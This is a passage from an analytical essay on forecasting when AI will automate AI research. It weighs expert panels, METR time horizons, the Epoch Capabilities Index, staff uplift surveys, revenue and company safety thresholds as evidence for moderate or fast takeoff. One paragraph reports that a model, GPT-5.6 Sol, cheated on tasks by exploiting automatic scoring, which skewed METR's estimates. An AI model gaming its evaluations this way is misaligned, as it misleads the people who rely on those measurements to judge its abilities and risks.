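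| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, a single system that passes several tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

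*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives dates that assume AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts' median date is 2050, but their median probability that AGI arrives this century is 80%. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which puts the unconditional median later than 2050. The calculation is approximate because medians of different questions don't combine exactly, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts seem to expect AGI sooner than they do.

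These sources don't give a single outside view. The Metaculus forecasters, about 1,900 on the harder question, expect a general system almost two decades before the institute's experts expect AGI, even though only the Metaculus definition requires physical skill. The experts' definition is much stricter in other ways, since it covers every occupation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and its respondents answered before AI agents could do much software engineering.

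Panels have two advantages over models. They include people who doubt the idea of a strong feedback loop, and no single choice of parameter can move their result by ten years. But most members spend far less time on the question than a modeller does, and a median date doesn't show whether they disagree about the mechanism or about the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Panels also aren't fully independent of the published models, because members can read them before they answer.

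For the AC or the SAR, a weight of 10–20% seems reasonable. Panels shouldn't supply the central date, since none of these questions is about AI research. They are more useful for deciding how much probability to leave for the 2040s and beyond, where models depend on growth rates that nobody has observed. A forecaster can use them to set the slow alternative in her mixture. If she gives that alternative 20% of the total weight instead of 10%, the median in the worked example moves to mid-2032. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is still 12%, so she would have to take an early arrival seriously.

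### Working back from a date to a path

A forecast date can be tested sooner if the forecaster works out what has to happen before it. Greenblatt did this in late 2025 with Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Anthropic had given no clear probability, so he assumed it meant around 50%. He also turned its description into tests of whether AI could automate practically all AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would consider the forecast wrong.

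He based the shape of the path on *AI 2027*, in which comparable AI appears in September 2027. He estimated that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. That left 17 months for progress that takes about 27 months in the scenario, so he compressed the schedule to roughly 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do on this path |
|---|---|---|
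| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Practically all AI research |
| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. To meet the full schedule, AI would have to start improving much faster than its past trend almost immediately, and he doubted that its help with research could cause this in time. Even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could make up the difference, but he thought ones large enough to break the trend in software engineering came about once a decade.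 He also thought one to four years could plausibly pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI. He gave Anthropic's forecast a probability of about 6%.

Working backwards also checks whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Greenblatt thought that powerful AI by early 2027 would be less than 50% likely even if AI had automated all engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026. If powerful AI could arrive by then only if that milestone had been reached, he would have to give the milestone a probability above 12% to be consistent with his 6% for powerful AI.

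He also wrote down in advance how he would respond to faster progress. If engineers were working three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks several weeks long, he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15% and put his median for powerful AI at the start of 2031. Such commitments make it harder to explain away a surprise later. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt underestimated how much AI progress would speed up in 2026. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15–1.3, whereas METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2. The higher estimate doesn't make the March 2027 date likely, since the path also requires AI to do practically all research engineering by December.

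The worked mixture requires a path of this kind for each model. Suppose coding uplift is 2 at the end of 2026 and the AC threshold is 20, so AI's contribution must grow from 1 to 19. The moderate model's median is six years away and the fast model's is two. If the contribution grows at a constant rate, the paths for 2027 are as follows.

| End of quarter | Moderate model | Fast model | Average with 60/40 weights |
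|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2027 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2027 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Q3 2027 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Q4 2027 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The forecaster should keep all three columns. An uplift of 3.7 at the end of 2027 would match the average but be well above the moderate path and well below the fast one. If she had kept only the average, she would conclude that nothing unexpected had happened.

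She also needs a range around each path, because these values describe only a typical run of each model. The fast model gives a 30% chance that the AC arrives by the end of 2027, and in those runs uplift has reached 20 by then. A simple model is enough to calculate a path for one indicator, but a detailed model is more useful for several because it projects uplift, time horizons and effective compute from the same assumptions, which keeps their expected values consistent.

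## Public measures of capability as leading indicators

A forecaster who has written down a path for each model needs measurements to compare with those paths. An indicator is useful if it moves well before the milestone and the models predict different values for it. She also needs to know how much it varies through chance or changes of method. Every model in her mixture predicts that time horizons will keep rising, so another rise won't help her choose between them. The rate of increase might help, but only if the models' predictions differ by more than the measurement error.

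### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

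probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1. Claude Mythos Preview's results were close to that ratio. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours.

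A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

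When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (Kwa et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Estimates of how fast horizons are growing have changed several times since.

| Reading | Doubling time | Growth in a year† |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2024, original task suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
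| Since 2024, suite of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Press account of METR's November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

† Arithmetic from the doubling times.

The fall in the estimated doubling time from 109 to 89 days came entirely from a change of tasks. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most other errors affect the horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those completion times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster should therefore compare growth rates within one suite and put little weight on any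 single horizon. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate and has not been tested.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can make it slightly or much harder for AI, depending on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

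Published time horizons suggest that the recent acceleration in AI capability is real. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures imply that the horizon doubled about every six months over the easier stretch, from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months over the harder stretch, from o1 to Opus 4.6. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the second doubling time would be under five months.

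Faster growth could come from a new training method rather than from AI doing AI research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. On that view, the acceleration is temporary. The 3.6-month figure from November shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### The ceiling of the task suite

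METR can measure a model's time horizon precisely only if its test suite contains tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model's time horizon therefore had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up.

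Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more near this upper limit. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

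A single estimate in this range can be very unreliable. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three values, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the automatic scoring instead of doing the task. Counting these runs as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. With so few long tasks, this choice can move the whole curve. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

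METR published its newest benchmark report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The report added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new chart, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure and the doubling time of 3.6 months come secondhand from *The Information*, through Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), so they are best treated as approximate.

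Adding longer tasks may not kethe time-horizon measure useful for long. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, whereas a month-long project divides fairly well and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If all large projects divided cleanly, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But the time horizon could still rise sharply at some point for this reason, even without AI speeding up AI research, so a sudden bend in the curve wouldn't prove that a fast takeoff was underway.

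METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement; the AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Unlike task length, the measure includes the cost of experiments, but so far it covers one heavily optimised problem and rests on a very uncertain estimate of human costs.

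### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the ECI by fitting the results of many models on many benchmarks at once. The fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's expected score. Some models have scores on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones, so the index can compare systems that share no benchmarks. It also keeps working when scores on one benchmark reach the ceiling, as long as harder benchmarks remain.

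In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. Other estimates of the yearly rise are close. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

A steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in most other measures, because the index behaves like a logarithm of effective compute. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If ECI rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase, which matches the four-month doubling time. ECI and time horizons therefore provide much the same information, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as separate confirmations.

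On this scale, a continuing trend is a straight line, and a strengthening feedback loop bends the line upwards. Anthropic's own index has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier, 14 points a year, shows no acceleration of that size.

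The frontier also moves only when a company releases a model. If a release slips by two months, the index falls 2.5 points behind its trend with no change in the underlying research. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

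### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research show how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he estimated the 50% horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years of human work, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had previously expected a gap of about four times, but he thought one of well over 100 times was plausible.

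These tasks suit AI for two reasons. Developers can easily train AI on them because an automatic check supplies the reward. The AI can also write its own tests as it works and revise until the program passes, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks this second advantage accounts for most of the gap. On tasks that developers can score but the AI can't check for itself, the AI performs more like it does on work that nobody can check easily.

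Real work inside AI companies is harder still, but estimates of the difference vary. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks was a half or a third of the horizon on METR's suite. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the disagreement comes from how each measures human time. Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR times. Dividing his ratios by ten gives about three and four, close to Greenblatt's two or three. But ten is the top of the range, so some of the gap is probably because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks.

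METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. For the November report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similarly uneven success rates on real research work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models.

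This unevenness matters for the choice between models because most AI research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. Greenblatt thinks time horizons on easily checked software tasks are already growing faster than exponentially, while AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. If both trends continue, companies will automate much of their engineering and then have to wait for AI's research judgement to improve, as in a moderate-acceleration model. A fast takeoff requires AI's performance on the harder parts of research to catch up with its performance on easily checked tasks.

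### Compute, spending and power

Chip supply, capital spending and power capacity change more slowly than benchmark scores, because companies have to commit money and secure electricity long before a new data centre can train a model. They are therefore poor guides to the next two quarters, but they help set limits on forecasts for the years after that. They matter most for moderate-acceleration models, in which acceleration depends on a growing supply of compute.

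At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If physical compute stopped growing, effective compute would at first grow only fivefold a year, and ECI would rise about nine points a year instead of 15. Both rates would then fall further as the shortage of chips for experiments slowed software progress. A moderate forecast for 2029 should therefore be checked against what companies are ordering and building in 2027.

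Suppose ECI unexpectedly starts to rise by 22 points a year. By the same arithmetic, compute would have to grow 8.6-fold a year to cause this alone, with software still improving fivefold. If spending and power aren't growing fast enough to support that, better software is the more likely cause, though extra chips for experiments may have helped produce it. Spending figures alone can't identify the cause, because companies also buy chips to serve customers.

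Training compute may also be an early indicator of research taste. Greenblatt thinks that taste outside heavily trained fields comes mostly from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. He expected a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining. If taste doesn't improve much in models trained at the larger scale, that would be evidence against a fast takeoff.

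### What the models predict for the first half of 2027

The table compares predictions for the end of June 2027 with the position at the end of 2026. The moderate and fast columns use the worked mixture's two paths for coding uplift, which rises from 2 to about 2.3 on the moderate path and about 3.1 on the fast path.

| Indicator | Latest value | Typical error | Publication lag | Trend continuation | Moderate acceleration | Fast takeoff |
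|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | Factor of 2 or more | 1–3 months | 2.8 times as long† | 2.9 times† | 3.1 times† |
| ECI of the best public model | 161 in August 2026; since then two newer models have taken the lead | 2–3 points† | Weeks | +7.5 points† | +7.7† | +8.2† |
| Open-ended research tasks | METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Unknown; few tasks | 1–3 months | Rarely useful‡ | Sometimes useful‡ | Often useful‡ |
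| AI chips, with the spending and power behind them | Stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | Estimates of compute growth range from 2.6- to 3.3-fold | A quarter or more | 1.8 times as many† | 1.8 times† | 1.8 times† |

† Arithmetic from published rates and the worked mixture. ‡ Judgement, with no published forecast behind it.

The first two rows come from Greenblatt's conversion of labour uplift into overall progress. By the end of June, progress is about 6% faster than at the start on the moderate path and 20% faster on the fast one. The gains average 3% and 9% over the six months, which raises the ECI trend's 7.5 points to 7.7 and 8.2. The time horizons are calculated from those figures at five points per doubling. The calculation assumes coding uplift applies to all research staff and leaves out the wait for new training runs, so it probably exaggerates the differences.

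The differences between the two models' predictions are much smaller than the errors. If horizons now double every 3.6 months instead of every four, they will be 3.2 times as long by June without any acceleration, which is slightly more growth than the fast model predicts from a four-month doubling time. A forecaster who doesn't know the present doubling time to within 10% therefore can't use two quarters of time-horizon data to choose between the models. After a year, the fast path is about 3.3 ECI points above the trend and the moderate path is 0.9 points above it, so a clear difference might appear around the end of 2027, but under the fast model there is a 30% chance that the AC will have arrived by then.

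Publication lags delay the evidence further. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, and METR added its time horizon on 8 May. In those ten weeks, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about half. METR also skips some models, so a gap in its chart doesn't mean progress has stopped.

Open-ended tasks could distinguish the models sooner, because they test research taste, which the models disagree about most. METR would first have to measure how noisy the scoring is, for instance by having several researchers score the same set of evaluations, some designed by AI and some by people, without knowing which are which.

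## Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

Coding uplift distinguishes the models much better than benchmark scores do. In the worked mixture, it reaches 2.6 on the moderate path and 5.4 on the fast path by the end of 2027, while the two paths differ by only two or three ECI points. Public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic argued in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

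That also makes the evidence hard to trust. The companies choose what to measure and publish, and their definitions differ. They also have conflicting incentives. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think AI is speeding up its research, but it may face stricter duties under its own safety policy once the speed-up passes a set level. Even after seeing some non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe.

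### Controlled studies of uplift

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*) with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. This is an uplift of 0.84, compared with the 1.25 implied by their own estimate after the trial.

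Those models are long out of date, so the trial is poor evidence about uplift today. It is still good evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because participants were wrong about whether AI had helped them even just after finishing the work.

A follow-up METR published in February 2026 found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This bias probably gets worse as the tools improve. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and refuse to join, while the other half work 10% faster. The trial then measures an uplift of 1.1, no matter how much the first group's uplift grows.

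An AI company could avoid most of this problem by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, because few engineers would refuse to spend two weeks with a model they were happy with a month earlier. A series of such trials would measure how fast uplift is growing, which matters more for estimating when the AC will arrive than the exact level of uplift today.

### Staff surveys

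Anthropic has asked its staff about uplift several times, and their answers have risen quickly.

| Date | Who answered | AI system | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic staff | Models of the time | 1.25 |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Median of about 4 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean of 4 |
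| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6† |
| October 2026 | Staff using the strongest internal model | Unreleased model | About 12 |

† Half the October figure, following a press account that it had doubled.

The March poll comes secondhand from the news site gentic.news. The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average answer, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as the upper end. METR, which saw the polls during its investigation at Anthropic, considered them very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

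METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier survey of model use for its small sample, the granularity and framing of its questions, and respondents' poor calibration. The Opus 4.6 survey had only 16 respondents, so removing the highest answer lowers the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2.

Measured speedups can overstate the value of AI when they include tasks that staff would never have started without it, and larger samples don't solve this problem. Suppose AI lets an engineer build a chart in one hour instead of eight, but the chart is worth only an hour of her time. She completed the task eight times faster, yet the company gained nothing. In a 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. METR considers surveys flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, but useful because they are cheap and can address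 questions that other methods can't.

Kokotajlo defended the Anthropic surveys by arguing that a steady exaggeration would leave the doubling time unchanged. This is true if staff always overstate AI's contribution (uplift minus one) by the same factor. If they instead overstate uplift itself by a constant factor, the argument fails when uplift is low. Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 2025 figure by 1.5 gives 0.83, which would mean that AI was slowing staff down and that its contribution, being negative, had no doubling time.

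Later figures are less sensitive to this. The rise from 4 in April to 12 in October is 1.9 doublings of AI's contribution as reported, or 2.1 after dividing both figures by 1.5. Either way, the contribution doubled about every three months, which is faster than Kokotajlo's five months. But the respondents and probably the wording changed between April and October, and the October polls covered staff with access to the strongest model, who may benefit most.

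The level of uplift is less believable than its growth. An uplift of 12 is less than one doubling below Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 and would put the AC in early 2027. By Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 12 across all research staff would make overall progress about three times as fast, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about two.

### Shares of work done by AI

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The blogger therandomarchivist's *2027* reports that Claude at least collaborated with researchers on more than 90% of the measured tasks. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a new rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

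A larger problem is that the index doesn't show whether AI is replacing human work or adding to it. If people still lead 100 tasks a month and Claude takes on 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the total, but the researchers are no faster. If Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100 tasks, its share would be the same, but the researchers could finish the other 74 in about three quarters of the time.

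Forecasts from the index depend heavily on the choice of curve. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated it to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaching full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published values gives 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. If the odds instead keep multiplying at their recent rate, the share reaches 92% by February 2027. Two values aren't enough to distinguish these curves, and the last tasks may be much harder than the first.

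OpenAI's records suggest which tasks those will be. OpenAI classified the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work and found that every type had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. However, running time is an input, and it includes time spent on failed attempts.

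The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, so the share has little room to rise, and both models predict that it will stay high. It also doesn't account for human review, which has become the new constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The amount of code is a somewhat more useful measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Given the 80% share, people may still have been writing up to 1.6 times as much code as before, so much of Claude's code was probably additional. In his July note for METR, Kwa calculated that an eightfold rise implies researcher uplift of more than two from coding agents alone under each of several economic models. He assumed that a line of code was as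 useful and concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

To see how much this assumption matters, suppose code has a weight of one third in research output and nothing else changes. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the code increase is effectively fourfold, and output rises only 1.6 times.

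### Real tasks inside companies

Success rates on researchers' own tasks are closer to what a forecaster wants to know. At OpenAI, an AI classifier reviews coding-agent sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the rates in either direction.

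Naam estimated 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google from these data, a November update from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google. OpenAI's figures imply a horizon shorter than 16 minutes, but Naam raised its success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The horizons he extrapolated from ECI are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He puts the overestimate in *AI 2027* at more than 100-fold.

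A constant gap wouldn't change the expected rate of progress. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so the gap matters a great deal if a forecaster treats the benchmark horizon as the length of real tasks that AI can do. A forecaster who set a very long benchmark horizon for the AC, partly because benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, has already allowed for at least some of the gap. Naam acknowledges that METR and the scenario's authors expected a gap.

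His claim that the gap at OpenAI widened from June to October is a more serious problem for fast-takeoff models. The best reply is that researchers give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Two tasks that would each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty, so the success rate on tasks of a given length may barely rise even as AI becomes much more capable.

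An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such changes. The table assumes that a fixed share of tasks fail regardless of length, for example because the request is impossible, and that success on the rest follows METR's curve with k = 1.

| Tasks that fail regardless of length | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 6.3% |
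| 20% | 0% |

If AI's underlying horizon doubled between June and October while the share of impossible or hopelessly vague requests rose from 10% to 15%, the measured 80% horizon would not change. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove failures on such requests, and he writes that uncertainty about its size hardly affects his conclusions. But an adjustment that stays the same every month can't correct for a change in the mix of tasks.

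His comparison also covers only four months, about one doubling on METR's trend, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. During those months, OpenAI also restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments, which may have kept some staff from using it for everyday work. Slow growth over this period is therefore moderate evidence for a moderate-acceleration model. OpenAI could test the claim properly by saving a few hundred requests from its researchers and running each new model on them.

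Short horizons are also compatible with high uplift. Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour, and she needs five minutes to give it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds half the time and she does the task herself when it fails, she spends 35 minutes on average and works 1.7 times as fast. The agent would be useless without her, though, because nobody else would notice its failures. So Naam's figures are a stronger argument against an imminent AC, which has to work without human engineers, than against current estimates of uplift.

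### Research taste

Measures of research taste matter most for takeoff speed. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in the P-Zero evaluation, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised two of his taste parameters in response to the evaluation.

Anthropic has tested a narrower skill by comparing Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with the researcher's own. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence of improvement, but the choice of a next step is much easier to judge than the choice of a research direction that may take months to produce results.

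How fast the trend looks also depends on the units. On TasteVal, another test of research judgement, AI's score recently doubled every three months when measured in experimental compute, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget, according to therandomarchivist. Both figures could describe the same improvement if the first measure counts the compute that good choices save and if doubling the compute for experiments improves the final result by about 15%.

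The compute measure is probably closer to the AI Futures Model's definition, in which a researcher with twice the taste needs half as many experiments. A forecaster who entered 14.6 months as the doubling time for taste could therefore predict a takeoff that is far too slow. She should check the test's documentation before relying on either figure. Neither figure covers skill far beyond the human level.

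### Revenue

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it is only loosely linked to research speed. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an 81-fold annualised rate in the first quarter of 2026, which means it tripled in three months. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, as in the AI Futures Project's revenue method, a tripling corresponds to about seven points, or two normal quarters of progress.

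Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers and prices could rise only so far. OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly, so some of the increase may have come from customers who switched from OpenAI. The combined revenue of the leading developers would be a better indicator, since switching between them doesn't affect it.

Even then, revenue doesn't show what caused a model to improve. A better model can attract customers whether its developers relied on AI, bought more chips or had a good idea themselves, and a forecaster needs to know which it was to measure the feedback loop. Todd thought AI uplift was probably too small to explain the jump in capability with Mythos Preview.

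### Declared thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, states that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released externally that meets the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not meet that level. The card's wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the five tests: finding out why past OpenAI experiments failed, writing fast code for OpenAI's chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an already trained model, and building models for machine-learning competitions. therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut training time by 43% in the small-model test and Sol cut it by 15%. The two models scored very close to each other on OpenAI's version of the ECI, so that general index did not reflect a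 large difference in a skill that matters for research. None of the five tests measures how much faster OpenAI's own research has become.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which concerns the pace of research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster but estimated that the speed had not yet doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After METR's investigation, Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he found it hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research, and he promised a report on where the company stands against the policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

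Google's leaders have made looser statements. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, and chief executive Sundar Pichai expected this to speed up training and releases over the next year. Neither remark is a finding under a safety framework. Nor is OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which refers to the company's goal of building a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction.

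### How far each indicator should move a forecast

An indicator deserves more weight if the moderate and fast models predict clearly different values for it and if the company can't easily change the result through its choice of method. A reasonable ranking by these two criteria, from most to least important, is as follows.

| Indicator | Latest reading | How far it should move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
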